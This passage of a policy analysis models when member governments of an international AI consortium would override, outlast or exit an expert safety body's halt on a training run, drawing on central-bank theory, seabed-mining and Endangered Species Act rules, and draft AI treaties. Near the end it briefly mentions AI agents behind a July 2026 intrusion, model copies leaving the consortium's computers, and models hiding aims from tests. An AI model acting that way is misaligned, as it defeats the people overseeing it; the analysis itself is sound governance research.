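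A race can also weaken a halt because, if the rival is likely to build the same dangerous system, stopping the consortium's run prevents only part of the expected damage. If it prevents half, the benefit of halting falls from 4 to 2 while the loss stays at 20, so the states gain 18 from resuming rather than 16. A treaty that also restrained the rival would reduce the loss from a halt and increase the damage the halt prevents.

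### Leaving instead of overriding

States can also resume the work by leaving the consortium or openly breaking its rules. The exit cost, *b*, is what they lose by doing so, including partners, money, shared computing power and trust. States that want to resume will choose the option that loses them less, so a halt holds only while the gain from resuming is no greater than the smaller of *c* and *b*. Raising *c* above *b* gives the halt no extra protection.

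An absolute veto in effect makes *c* infinite, but the halt is still only as strong as *b*. Costa similarly argues that a constitutional guarantee can make overruling a central bank very costly but never infinitely so, and that even strongly democratic countries often override their institutions in a war. Walsh describes the general difficulty as moving the commitment problem from one promise to another. A government that can't commit itself to low inflation promises instead to leave the bank alone, and then has to keep that promise. Moving the problem can still help, because breaking up an institution in public damages a government's reputation more than quietly changing a policy.

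Suppose that *c* = 8 and *b* = 14, and that a breach of the rules breaks up the consortium.

| *L* | Gain from resuming | With an override that costs 8 | With an absolute veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | The halt holds | The halt holds |
| 14 | 10 | States override and the consortium survives | The halt holds |
| 20 | 16 | States override and the consortium survives | States break the rules, the run resumes and the consortium breaks up |

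The absolute veto saves halts when the gain lies between *c* and *b*. When the gain exceeds *b*, the consortium breaks up and the halt is lost too. Which rule is better depends on how often each case arises and how bad a break-up would be. Suppose a drafter who trusts the experts expects three halts in ten to produce a gain between 8 and 14, and one in ten to produce a gain above 14. On average, the absolute veto would save three halts before one led to a break-up. It is then the better rule unless a break-up is more than three times as bad as losing a halt.

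A break-up could well be that bad. After a lawful override, the same experts still supervise the run and can halt it again if they find something worse. If the consortium breaks up, whoever holds the chips and the partly trained model continues without them, and some of the other states may start their own projects. But if the overridden halt would have prevented a catastrophe, preserving the consortium would hardly make up for it.

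The exit cost also varies from state to state, and it matters most for states that could continue the work alone. If New Zealand left Forethought's consortium, the run would stay stopped, but the United States could leave and restart it in the data centres on its soil. The American exit cost probably falls as the model nears completion, because the United States needs its partners' money less. A race could therefore raise *L* just as *b* is falling.

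Designers can try to raise *b*, for example by making a departing state forfeit its investment, but this may deter states from joining. In exchange-rate policy, *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies what policymakers would lose by breaking a commitment as a key reason they hesitate to make strong ones.

Governments can avoid a halt by overriding it, leaving the consortium, amending the charter, or replacing the experts. A halt is therefore only as hard to avoid as the easiest of these routes.

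### Making a halt short enough to survive

The inequality also shows how a safety body might soften its halts. In the race, suppose the experts want to stop the run for 180 days, and the states lose 1 for every nine days, or 20 in total. The gain from resuming is 16, twice the override cost *c*, so the experts can expect an override. If they ask for 108 days instead, the loss falls to 12 and the gain to 8, which is no more than *c*. The governments then let the halt stand, as long as they believe 108 days is enough to remove the danger.

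If the experts asked for more time than they needed, the threat of an override does some good. But if the tests take 180 days, a 108-day halt may achieve almost nothing, because the run restarts before the results arrive. This differs from monetary policy, where a central bank that makes half the change it wanted still gets about half the effect.

The experts could concede more than time. They could halt a model's release but permit internal use, or let the run continue with more monitoring. Either may be a sensible compromise in some cases, but outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the experts chose it on technical grounds or because they expected governments to override a stricter halt. One modest protection would be to make the experts record their estimate of the danger, and the halt they think it justifies, before they consult any government.

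Even with an absolute veto, experts who fear that a long halt will break up the consortium still have a reason to shorten the halt until the gain from resuming falls to *b*.

### Nine governments with different numbers

Both Lohmann's model and the inequality treat the governments as a single decision-maker, but the nine states would disagree about *L*, *p* and *D*. In a race, a state that puts the danger at 2% gains 16 from resuming, while one that puts it at 10% gains nothing. The voting rule then determines which states' estimates prevail.

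The nearest model with several governments is Dixit's (2000) *A Repeated Game Model of Monetary Union*, in which countries face different shocks and so have different reasons to want political intervention in their common central bank. The best rule moves policy towards what the worst-hit country wants, far enough to keep that country cooperating. Walsh adds that if governments lose enough by overturning the bank's policy, the bank doesn't need to make this adjustment for some range of shocks. In a consortium, the state to appease would be the one with the most to gain from resuming relative to what it would lose by leaving. That is probably the large state, even if the charter requires equal treatment.

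The inequality also assumes that states use an honest *p*. Suppose *L* = 20 and *c* = 8, and the experts put the danger at 8%. If governments accept that figure, their gain from resuming is 4 and the halt holds. If they persuade themselves that the danger is 5%, the gain is 10 and they override. No test is likely to settle which figure is right, and governments that fear a rival have a strong motive to believe the lower one. The experts are tempted to exaggerate the danger. If they believe it is 5%, they can prevent an override by reporting 8%, though probably only a few times before governments begin to discount their estimates.

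For the worst catastrophes, honesty about *p* matters far more than the size of *c*. If *D* is 20,000 rather than 200, states in a race with no override cost override when they estimate the danger at below 0.1%. An override cost of 8 lowers that threshold only to 0.06%. The extra deterrent is unnecessary for governments that take the danger seriously and has little effect on those that think it is practically zero. A high override cost mainly deters overrides when the danger is serious but limited.

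Finally, the safety body has to know the costs to judge how far it can go. In Lohmann's model, the bank knows exactly what an override would cost the government. A real safety body would have to guess. Guessing too high would provoke an override, and guessing too low would lead it to soften halts that governments would have tolerated. It may not know *L* either, because a government's view of the race can depend on secret intelligence. Halac and Yared's model allows for something similar, since only the central bank sees how much political pressure it is under.

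Economists have struggled to measure the cost of overriding even for central banks, which have existed for centuries. When De Haan and Van 't Hag tested predictions from a theory built on Lohmann's model, the data didn't support them. Eijffinger and Schaling object that the test used legal measures of how strict a bank was, while the theory concerned the cost of overruling it. A consortium would start with no record, so its first override would provide the first real evidence of the cost. That override might also change the cost, because governments that had overridden a halt once without much trouble would expect less trouble the next time.

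## Override by supermajority

A supermajority sets the override cost in votes. States that want to resume a run must win over some that don't, and the threshold determines how many. With a default that keeps the work stopped, a charter could put the rule like this:

> A halt stays in force until the safety body lifts it or member states holding at least two thirds of all votes decide to resume the work.

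This wording counts votes rather than states, so a state's share of the funding matters. It excludes no member. The supermajority is a share of all votes, including those not cast, so abstaining helps keep the run stopped. Changing any of these rules can change whether an override passes.

The table applies several thresholds to the nine-state example, in which one state holds 52% of the votes and the other eight hold 6% each.

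| An override needs | Smallest group that can override | Small states needed to block the large one |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all votes | The large state alone (52%) | They can't block it |
| Two thirds of all votes | The large state and three small ones (70%) | Six |
| Three quarters of all votes | The large state and four small ones (76%) | Five |
| Two thirds of all votes and six of the nine states | The large state and five small ones (82%) | Four |

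The eight small states hold 48% of the votes, so they can never override a halt without the large state. The threshold therefore matters only when the large state wants to resume, which is probably the usual case.

Requiring six of the nine states, the test Forethought applies to major decisions, adds more protection than raising the threshold from two thirds to three quarters of the votes. The large state would need two more allies rather than one more. The six-state requirement is also less sensitive to changes in the shares. If the large state's share grew to 60% and the others fell to 5% each, it would need only two allies to reach two thirds of the votes but still five to reach six states.

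The large state can choose which allies to approach. Under a two-thirds rule, it needs votes from only the three small states that are easiest to persuade, perhaps because they already doubt the experts or because they depend on the large state for chips or military protection. The fourth and fifth will probably want more in return.

### Abstentions and exclusions

Some international bodies count only the votes of members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions. In the nine-state example, that wording would make an override much easier.

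| Small states that abstain | Votes cast | Allies the large state needs to reach two thirds of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Three |
| One | 94% | Two |
| Two | 88% | Two |
| Three | 82% | One |
| Four | 76% | None |

If only votes cast count and four small states abstain, the large state has 52 of 76 votes, or 68%, and can restart the run even if the other four small states vote against it. If all votes count, it still needs three small states to vote yes. The difference matters because a government that refuses to vote for an override may be willing to abstain.

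The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a partial remedy. *SECTION 4. THE AUTHORITY* governs the body that regulates deep-sea mining. In that body's assembly, each member state has one vote, and matters of substance need the support of two thirds of those present and voting. Those two thirds must include a majority of the members taking part in the session. In the nine-state consortium, a similar minimum would achieve nothing if it counted weighted votes, because the large state already holds a majority of them. If it counted states, at least five of the nine would have to vote yes, however many abstained.

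Excluding a state can have the same effect as an abstention. If the consortium suspends four small states and removes their votes from the total, the large state again has 68%. The simplest protection is to fix the list of voters on the day of the halt and keep a suspended state's votes in the total.

A charter might also bar a state with a conflict of interest, such as the run's host, from voting. If the large state is the host, two thirds of the remaining votes means six of the eight small states. Those six could vote to restart a run in the large state's data centres against its wishes, but they would have no way to carry out the decision. A better rule would ignore the host's vote to resume but count its vote to keep the run stopped.

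### What a higher threshold buys

A higher threshold makes governments less likely to override a sound halt but more likely to leave a mistaken one in place.

Suppose each of the nine states judges a halt wrongly 30% of the time, and that one state's errors have nothing to do with another's. Suppose also that the charter counts states equally. If *m* states are enough for an override, they override a sound halt whenever at least *m* of them err together. The probability of this is the sum, for every *k* from *m* to 9, of

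C(9, *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* states out of nine. For mistaken halts, where a vote to override is correct, 0.3 and 0.7 change places.

| States needed to override | Sound halts they override | Mistaken halts they override |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Six | 2.5% | 73.0% |
| Seven | 0.4% | 46.3% |
| Eight | 0.04% | 19.6% |
| Nine | 0.002% | 4.0% |

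Requiring a sixth state cuts wrong overrides by about three quarters, but the states then leave 27% of mistaken halts in place instead of 10%. If half of all halts are sound, requiring the sixth state is worthwhile when overriding a sound halt does more than 2.3 times as much harm as keeping a mistaken one. That threshold rises to 12.7 for a seventh state and 69 for an eighth. If the experts call halts more readily and only one in five is sound, the threshold for the sixth state is 9.3.

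A ratio of 69 could be reasonable if the danger is a catastrophe that kills millions of people. On this calculation alone, a drafter worried about such a catastrophe would require near-unanimity for an override. But requiring eight of nine states to agree would leave four fifths of mistaken halts in place, and governments that can't lift such halts during a race have more reason to leave the consortium or break its rules.

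Under weighted voting, no override can pass without the large state, which wrongly votes to override a sound halt 30% of the time. A two-thirds rule also requires at least three of the eight small states to make the same error, which happens 45% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a 13.4% chance that the consortium overrides a sound halt.

| An override needs | Sound halts they override | Mistaken halts they override |
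|---|---|---|
| More than half of all votes | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Two thirds of all votes | 13.4% | 69.2% |
| Three quarters of all votes | 5.8% | 65.9% |
| Two thirds of all votes and six of the nine states | 1.7% | 56.4% |
| Five of the nine states, counted equally | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Six of the nine states, counted equally | 2.5% | 73.0% |

On these numbers, requiring a simple majority of states overrides fewer sound halts and more mistaken ones than requiring two thirds of weighted votes. Requiring six of nine states likewise does better than requiring three quarters of weighted votes. Weighted voting makes the outcome depend so heavily on one government's judgement that a high threshold can't fully make up for it.

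The comparison assumes that the large state judges no better than the others. It may judge better, because it has more engineers and more testing capacity, or worse, because it has more to gain from resuming. The large state would be reluctant to join a consortium in which the small states could outvote it. The combined rule in the fourth row lets it keep its veto over any restart, but under that rule the states leave 44% of mistaken halts in place.

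### When all nine make the same mistake

The low error rates depend on the states making their mistakes independently. Suppose all nine rely on one intelligence report about the rival, and the report leads them to the wrong vote 30% of the time. They are then all right or all wrong together, so they override 30% of sound halts whether the charter requires five votes, six or all nine.

In a mixed case, the states rely on a shared report half the time and judge independently the other half. They then override 16.3% of sound halts under the six-state rule, 19.9% under a simple majority, and 15% even under unanimity. Requiring a sixth state cuts wrong overrides by less than a fifth, compared with three quarters when the errors were independent.

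Shared fear does similar damage even if each government decides independently. If the prospect of losing the race raises each state's chance of wrongly voting to resume from 30% to 60%, 48% of sound halts would be overridden under a six-state rule, compared with 73% under a simple majority. The higher threshold still helps, but overriding a sound halt is no longer unlikely.

Both problems would probably occur together in a consortium. Its members would mostly be allies, who would learn about the rival from the same few intelligence services and about the model from tests in the country that hosts it, and they would fear the same thing at the same time. A supermajority therefore protects a halt much better against one or two governments with unusual judgement or interests than against a race that frightens all nine members.

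A charter could make the votes somewhat more independent by giving every state's own testing institute access to the model, rather than only a summary of someone else's tests, and by requiring each government to record its estimate of the danger before it sees the others' estimates. Neither measure would help much if the decisive facts about the rival came from a single secret source.

### A seabed rule that protects approvals

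The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, has a voting rule that strongly protects its experts' advice when they recommend going ahead.

A company or state that wants to explore or mine the seabed must submit a plan of work. An expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, reviews the plan, and the Council, made up of 36 member states, decides whether to approve it. Under the 1994 agreement adopted by the UN General Assembly, the Council must approve a plan that the commission recommends unless two thirds of the members present and voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's four chambers. The chambers are groups of states with similar interests: four large consumers or importers of the minerals, four of the biggest investors in seabed mining, four major exporters, and the developing states among the other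 24 members.

This is a much higher barrier than two thirds. Even if all 36 members vote and 34 want to reject a plan, it still goes through when the other two are both among the four investors, because rejection needs a majority of the investors too. A plan also counts as approved if the Council takes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days.

The Council can override the experts' negative advice more easily than their positive advice. If the commission recommends against a plan, or makes no recommendation, the Council may approve it by two thirds of those voting, provided no chamber has a majority against. An evenly split chamber therefore prevents the Council from rejecting a recommended plan, but not from approving one the experts advised against.

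A consortium that copied these rules unchanged would protect the experts' permission to train a model better than their order to stop. To protect a halt, the drafters would have to reverse the rules, so that the run stays stopped by default and resumes only if two thirds of the votes, including a majority in every chamber, favour it. If the large state formed one chamber and the eight small states another, the large state would need five small ones, the same coalition that the six-of-nine test requires.

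At one meeting in 2014, according to the International Seabed Authority, the Council approved all seven exploration plans that the commission had recommended, including those from India, Singapore and the Cook Islands. This fits a rule that makes rejection difficult, but it doesn't prove that the rule was the reason, because the members may have had no objection to any of the plans.

Mining is a harder test. When a member state announced that it would sponsor an application for a mining plan after July 2023, Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) pointed out that the Council would have to consider it even without finished regulations. If the commission then recommended approval, the states that wanted to wait for the regulations would need two thirds of the vote and the support of every chamber to stop the plan. A rule written to give miners confidence could push the Council to decide before it had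 agreed on the standards.

### States that can amend an expert report

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, use a supermajority to protect what AI experts write rather than orders they give. Under their University of Oxford proposal, a committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write an annual report on AI for the United Nations, and a council of 40 member states would review it.

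The experts' text stands unless two thirds of the council, or 27 states, vote to change it. Each amendment needs its own vote. A state that can't gather the votes may add a footnote recording its dissent. Morse and colleagues contrast this with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which adopts its reports by consensus. They think AI moves too fast for consensus and want governments to intervene only on matters of broad concern.

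The proposal also gives governments leverage by requiring the council to approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two thirds. Fourteen states could therefore block approval, although changing a sentence would take 27. The experts might soften a passage to win those states over. A consortium could have a similar weakness if its experts needed the states' approval for a budget or a new safety standard while a halt was in force.

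The dissenting footnote would suit a consortium well because a government that thinks a halt is mistaken could record its objection while the halt stayed in place. If later tests proved the government right, the experts would have to answer for their decision. But the footnote would satisfy only a government that mainly wants to register its disagreement. A state loses far less from unwelcome wording in a report than from a halt to a multibillion-dollar training run.

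### Five votes out of seven

The US Endangered Species Committee can override something closer to a halt. Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, two wildlife agencies assess whether a federal project threatens a species' survival. If it does, the project can't lawfully proceed unless the agency behind it adopts an alternative that avoids the danger.

At first the law had no override. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee could not close its gates, because doing so would wipe out the only known population of the snail darter, a small fish. Congress responded that year by creating the committee, made up of six senior federal officials and a representative of the affected state. It was nicknamed the "God Squad" because its decisions can determine whether a species survives.

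Five of the seven members must vote in person for an exemption, so an absence counts as a vote against. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2017), the committee must also find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it matters regionally or nationally. The applicant must not have made commitments that rule out the alternatives, and must pay for measures to limit the harm for as long as the project lasts. The process can take 280 days.

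The committee has decided four cases.

| Project | Year | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tellico Dam, Tennessee | 1979 | Refused unanimously | Congress exempted the dam eight months later |
| Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | 1979 | Granted unanimously | The dam went ahead under limits on water use, with a $7.5 million fund for crane habitat |
| Timber sales, Oregon | 1992 | Granted by 5 votes to 2 for 13 of 44 sales | The land agency withdrew its request in 1993 and later dropped the sales |
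| Oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico | 2026 | Granted unanimously on national security grounds | Opponents sued |

Three other applications, for an oil refinery in Maine, a barge dock in Illinois and a dredging project in Florida, ended without a vote.

The five-vote threshold has never changed a result, since a simple majority of four would have produced the same decision in every case. It came closest to doing so in 1992, when the head of the Environmental Protection Agency and Oregon's representative voted against the timber sales, and one more dissenter would have blocked them. The threshold may have discouraged some agencies from applying, but the Congressional Research Service gives other reasons why applications are so rare. Applicants dislike the permanent costs, and few people want to side publicly with a species' extinction. The wildlife agencies and the project's backers also usually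 find a way to change the project during consultations.

A consortium could protect a halt with conditions as well as votes. The charter could require states that want to resume to show that no safer version of the run would be enough, and to pay for extra monitoring for as long as the model remains in use. These conditions make an override harder even when all nine governments agree, which a voting threshold can't do.

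Tellico also shows how the side that loses in a committee can turn to the legislature. The committee's chair, Interior Secretary Cecil Andrus, called the dam "ill-conceived and uneconomical", and not one member voted for it. Its supporters then attached an exemption to a spending bill, which needed only a bare majority in Congress and passed the Senate by 48 votes to 44.

Congress had earlier tried to favour the two dams by granting both an automatic exemption if the committee failed to decide their cases by February 8, 1979. The committee decided about two weeks before the deadline.

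### One official's finding

The Endangered Species Act has a separate route that largely bypasses the five-vote rule. If the Secretary of Defense finds an exemption necessary for national security, the committee "shall grant" it. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains that the law doesn't define national security or specify what the finding must contain.

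Nobody used this route for more than 47 years. Then, on March 13, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for an exemption for oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. The committee approved it unanimously on March 31, in a meeting that took 15 minutes, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation (2026). Members generally said that Hegseth's finding left them no discretion to refuse.

The exemption is far broader than a permit for one dam. It covers all current oil and gas leases in the affected area and new ones the government issues through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). The species most at risk is the Rice's whale, whose population was 51 in the most recent government estimate, from 2022.

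The government used its emergency power to prevent a possible halt to the drilling, although nobody had ordered one. In 2025, the marine wildlife agency concluded that the oil and gas programme was likely to jeopardise the whale, mainly because ships might strike it, but identified measures that would let the work continue. Time (2026) reported that Hegseth was concerned that lawsuits might halt production, and *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (2026), from the Harvard law programme EELP, likewise notes that his finding rested on the effects of litigation. The concern had some basis, because a court had struck down the agency's previous opinion in 2024. But *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections*, from Earthjustice, an environmental group that opposes the exemption, points out that the government had not denied any permits under the act.

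Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026) report in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas* that on June 25 a federal court dismissed environmental groups' challenge to the experts' 2025 opinion because the exemption had left nothing to decide. On November 23, a judge dismissed a challenge to the exemption itself because it belonged in an appeals court, leaving open whether the exemption was lawful (*Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*, 2026). Noe and colleagues note that a separate law protecting marine mammals still applies and has no comparable committee that could set it aside.

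Governments would probably ask for a national security clause in an AGI consortium too, since security is one of their main reasons for paying for it. If the charter required members to resume work whenever any government declared it necessary, a state with 6% of the votes could override a halt that the other eight wanted to keep. Reserving that power for the large state would in effect give it the override that the two-thirds rule denies it. Requiring a formal vote afterwards would add little protection, as the 15-minute meeting showed.

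A charter can allow for emergencies and still require a supermajority. One government's security finding could bring the vote forward to the same day, but the run would stay stopped unless two thirds of the votes and six of the nine states favoured resuming it.

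## Override after a delay, and halts that expire

A charter can set waiting periods as well as voting rules for lifting a safety halt. There are three kinds of waiting period, and each puts the burden of acting on different governments.

With a *waiting period*, member states may not vote to override the safety body's halt of a run until a fixed time has passed. After that, the run stays stopped until enough of them vote to resume it.

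An *expiring halt* ends after a fixed time unless the states vote to confirm it. Governments that agree with the experts therefore have to gather the votes to keep it, while the others only have to wait. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan has a similar rule inside the project, where keeping a run stopped for longer requires the agreement of more senior people.

An *expiring override* lets governments vote to resume the run for a limited time. The run stops again unless they renew the override, which puts the burden back on the governments that want to continue.

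The expiring halt is the risky one in the nine-state example, because the large state could end a halt by doing nothing.

| Confirming a halt takes | Who can end the halt by not voting |
|---|---|
| More than half of all votes | The large state alone |
| Two thirds of all votes | The large state alone, or any six small states |
| Five of the nine states | Any five states |

### Thirty days in two draft treaties

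*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains the clearest expiring rule in the AI literature. It appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would create an international agency. If waiting posed a security risk, the agency's director-general could immediately change how much computation a training run may use, how large a chip cluster can be before it needs monitoring, and which research is banned. Each change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's Executive Council approved it.

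The council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. It tries for 24 hours to reach a consensus, then decides by a simple majority of those present and voting. A tie ends the change, and failing to reach the quorum of ten members seems to end it too. Six governments that dislike a new limit could therefore stay away until day thirty and let it lapse without a vote.

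A different rule covers individual training runs. If monitoring turns up worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency can order a pause until it deems the run safe to continue. The order has no expiry date, and the article on training gives the council no vote on it. A plausible reason for the difference is that a new limit binds every developer in the world, while a pause order rests on evidence about particular runs. But the agency may also pause a whole "class of training runs". If it paused every run above a certain size, it would in effect lower the limit without triggering the thirty-day period. The council's surest response would be to recall the director-general, which takes a two-thirds majority.

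The treaty also sets a time limit for the agency. Developers must report medium-sized runs in advance, and a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days. The agency can extend this limit as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, but governments may appeal against excessive delay.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty described earlier, is a reworked version of this text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, published the draft in November 2025.

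| | Book's draft | MIRI's revision |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members, majority vote | The United States and China, which must both agree |
| Emergency limit after thirty days | Lapses unless a majority approves it | Lapses unless both approve it |
| No reply to a proposed medium-sized run | Counts as approval after thirty days | The run can't start |
| Order to pause a run | Lasts until the agency deems the run safe | The same, but either state can veto the agency's decisions |

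The revision tightens the rules for starting a run but makes it easier to lift a halt. Inspectors from both the United States and China must now be at the site and approve a medium-sized run in writing, so the developer no longer benefits if they don't respond. Under the book's draft, eight members would have had to oppose an emergency limit to end it if all 15 voted, but now one government can end it alone. Presumably, either government can also lift a pause order without waiting thirty days.

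A consortium could sensibly borrow the pause order from the book's draft and the rule on silence from the revision. The thirty-day expiry suits a general limit better than a halt. Under either treaty, the existing ban on very large runs still applies after an emergency limit lapses, but when a consortium's halt lapses, the run that worried the experts starts again.

### A century of delayed bills

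Since 1911, Britain's elected House of Commons has been able to override the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, after a delay. Before then, the Lords could block bills outright. The Parliament Act 1911 let the Commons pass most bills without the Lords' consent if it approved them in three successive sessions over at least two years. The Parliament Act 1949 cut this to two sessions and one year. The Lords can delay a bill purely about taxes or spending for only a month, but they keep an absolute veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years.

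Between 1914 and 2004, seven acts became law over the Lords' objections.

| Act | Purpose | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Government of Ireland Act 1914 | Self-government for Ireland | Parliament suspended it because of the First World War, and it never took effect |
| Welsh Church Act 1914 | End the Church of England's official status in Wales | Took effect in 1920 |
| Parliament Act 1949 | Shorten the Lords' delay | The highest court upheld it in 2005 |
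| War Crimes Act 1991 | Allow trials for Nazi-era war crimes | One conviction |
| European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 | Elect British members of the European Parliament from party lists | Applied at that year's election |
| Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 | Equal age of consent for gay men | Took effect in 2001 |
| Hunting Act 2004 | Ban hunting wild mammals with dogs | Took effect in 2005 |

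The Commons got all seven bills enacted. The delay arguably decided the outcome of one, because Britain was at war by the time Irish self-government became law in September 1914. The list doesn't include bills that governments weakened or never introduced because they couldn't wait that long. The delay probably has most of its influence on those bills, which are hard to count.

A delay can also be much shorter than it looks. The one-year period starts at the bill's first main debate in the Commons, so most of the year may have passed before the two chambers reach their final disagreement. The Lords blocked the European elections bill in November 1998, and it became law about two months later. If a consortium's waiting period started at the experts' first warning rather than at the halt, governments could likewise use it up before the halt began.

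Near an election, the Lords' delay can work as an absolute veto, since a government with less than a year left can't outlast it. This problem led to the 1949 act. The Labour government expected the Lords to use their two-year delay to block steel nationalisation until the next election, so it used the 1911 procedure to shorten the delay. Governments in a consortium could likewise wait out one delay and then vote to abolish all later ones, unless the charter's amendment clause prevents it.

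The Lords' one remaining absolute veto protects elections, which are the main check on the Commons once the Lords can only delay. A charter could likewise bar governments from ever overriding a halt on a few steps, however long they waited. Publishing a model's weights would be an obvious candidate, because nobody can undo it.

### Thirty days, ninety days or a year

In a race, the deadline that matters is when the rival catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These estimates, from November 2025, are based on comparisons of models that were public at the time, so they may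 be off if either country's developers hold back their best systems. Abecassis and colleagues give a range of three months to more than six for openly available models, which is at least consistent with the first figure.

If the lead is *g* days and the delay is *h* days, the lead left when the states may vote is

*g* − (1 − *f*)*h*

where *f* is the pace of the consortium's other work during the halt, as a fraction of its normal pace. The table assumes that everything stops, so *f* = 0. It also assumes that the rival keeps its pace.

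| Delay | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 days left | 150 days left | 700 days left |
| 90 days | None left | 90 days left | 640 days left |
| 365 days | 275 days behind | 185 days behind | 365 days left |

The harm a delay does depends on how far behind the nearest rival is. A year's wait is too long for the nine states, whose rival is six months behind. If China had stopped too, their lead would be two years, and the wait would use up half of it. A delay also does less harm if the halt lets other work continue. If the consortium kept working at half its normal pace, it would lose about 183 days over a year's delay and end up roughly level with the rival that is now six months behind.

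The cost model used earlier shows when a delay turns into an absolute veto. There, the whole six-month lead was worth 20 to the states, and resuming on day 0 was worth 16. Each nine days of waiting takes 1 off that, and after *h* days resuming is worth

16 − *h*/9

The states still gain 12.7 from resuming after 30 days and 6 after 90 days, so in both cases they wait out the delay and override. The gain reaches zero on day 144, more than a month before the rival catches up. A delay longer than 144 days has the same effect as providing no override, because the states no longer gain from resuming by the time they are allowed to vote.

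But the states could break the rules on day 0 instead of waiting. With the earlier exit cost of 14, doing so would be worth 2 to them, which is more than waiting for an override is worth if the delay exceeds 126 days. In this example, then, a 365-day delay would break the consortium rather than protect the halt. With a 90-day delay, the states would still do better to wait.

The time it takes to withdraw matters for the same reason. If an override takes 90 days and a state can withdraw overnight, withdrawal is the faster way to restart the run. MIRI's *Summary* of its revised agreement lists a 12-month notice period, during which the other parties can make sure the departing state doesn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence. A state with the chips on its own soil might ignore the notice period, but it would be openly violating the agreement.

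The calculation assumes that the consortium has nothing to gain from resuming once it has lost its lead. That may well be wrong, because a government whose rival has just overtaken it could want to resume more than ever. The states would then lose their lead during a year's delay and override the halt anyway, which is about the worst result for everyone.

It would be better for the states to fix the delay before each run starts, when they don't yet know whether the experts will halt it, than to set it in the charter. Nobody can choose the right number of days years in advance, because the lead will change and so will the amount of progress made in a month. If AI progress accelerates as sharply as Forethought expects, a 30-day delay could hold back as much progress as a far longer one does today. The charter could instead define the delay as a share of the lead. A delay of one third of the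 lead would last one month against a rival three months behind and eight months against a rival two years behind. But governments that want to resume would then have a reason to say that the rival is close, and their own intelligence services would supply the estimate.

### What the states could learn while waiting

A delay buys more if somebody uses it to find out whether the experts are right.

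Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The states resume if the run passes and leave it stopped if it fails. As before, *p* is the probability that the run is dangerous, and the damage would be 200. Resuming on day 0 is worth

20 − 200*p*

Waiting for the test is worth

(0.9 − 0.7*p*)*V* − 40*p*

The bracketed term is the chance that the run passes, *V* is the value of the lead that remains, and 40*p* is the expected damage from dangerous runs that the test misses. *V* is 16.7 if the test takes 30 days and 10 if it takes 90.

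Setting the two expressions equal gives the point at which waiting becomes worthwhile. The states should wait for a 30-day test if they think the danger is above about 3.4%, and for a 90-day test if they think it is above about 7.2%. Governments that put the danger at 2% would rather resume at once in either case, while experts who put it at 8% would want to wait even for the slower test. A compulsory waiting period makes a difference when governments think the danger is much lower than the experts do. It may also bring the two estimates together.

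How much a real test could show in 30 days depends on the danger. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic needed 19 days to fix a known flaw and fully restore its models. It is much harder to find out whether a model has aims it doesn't show in tests. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, nobody can say with certainty how today's models would act in situations unlike their training. If that is the worry, the experts may know little more on day 90 than on day 0, and the delay mostly gives the governments time to calm down or negotiate with the rival.

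The safety body also needs access to the halted model and enough chips to test it. Governments that want to end the halt control both, and could use up the waiting period by handing them over slowly. Both draft treaties partly address this by letting the agency demand saved copies of a model during training and refuse permission for a run if the developer doesn't give it enough access to the data. A consortium's charter could say that the waiting period starts when the experts have the model and pauses whenever they lose access to it.

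### When the model is already running

The arithmetic so far concerns a training run. Once the chips stop, the unfinished model is a file that can't do anything, so waiting is safe. But when people are already using a model, a halt has to take effect before anyone discusses it. OpenAI took four days to trace the July 2026 intrusion to its own agents. If a charter gave governments even one day to object before a halt took effect, agents like those would have another day to act.

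A waiting period before an *override* still helps here if the halt works, because it keeps the system off while engineers work out what happened. It does little if copies have already left the consortium's computers, or if the dangerous model belongs to the rival. It could do harm if the halt also covers the models engineers would use to track down the copies.

The two draft treaties barely address this point. Their pause orders apply to training runs, and neither mentions a model that a developer is using internally. The closest provision requires operators to power off chips when the agency can't verify what the chips are doing. That would apply to a running model, but only when verification fails, and a model can be dangerous even when inspectors know what its chips are doing.

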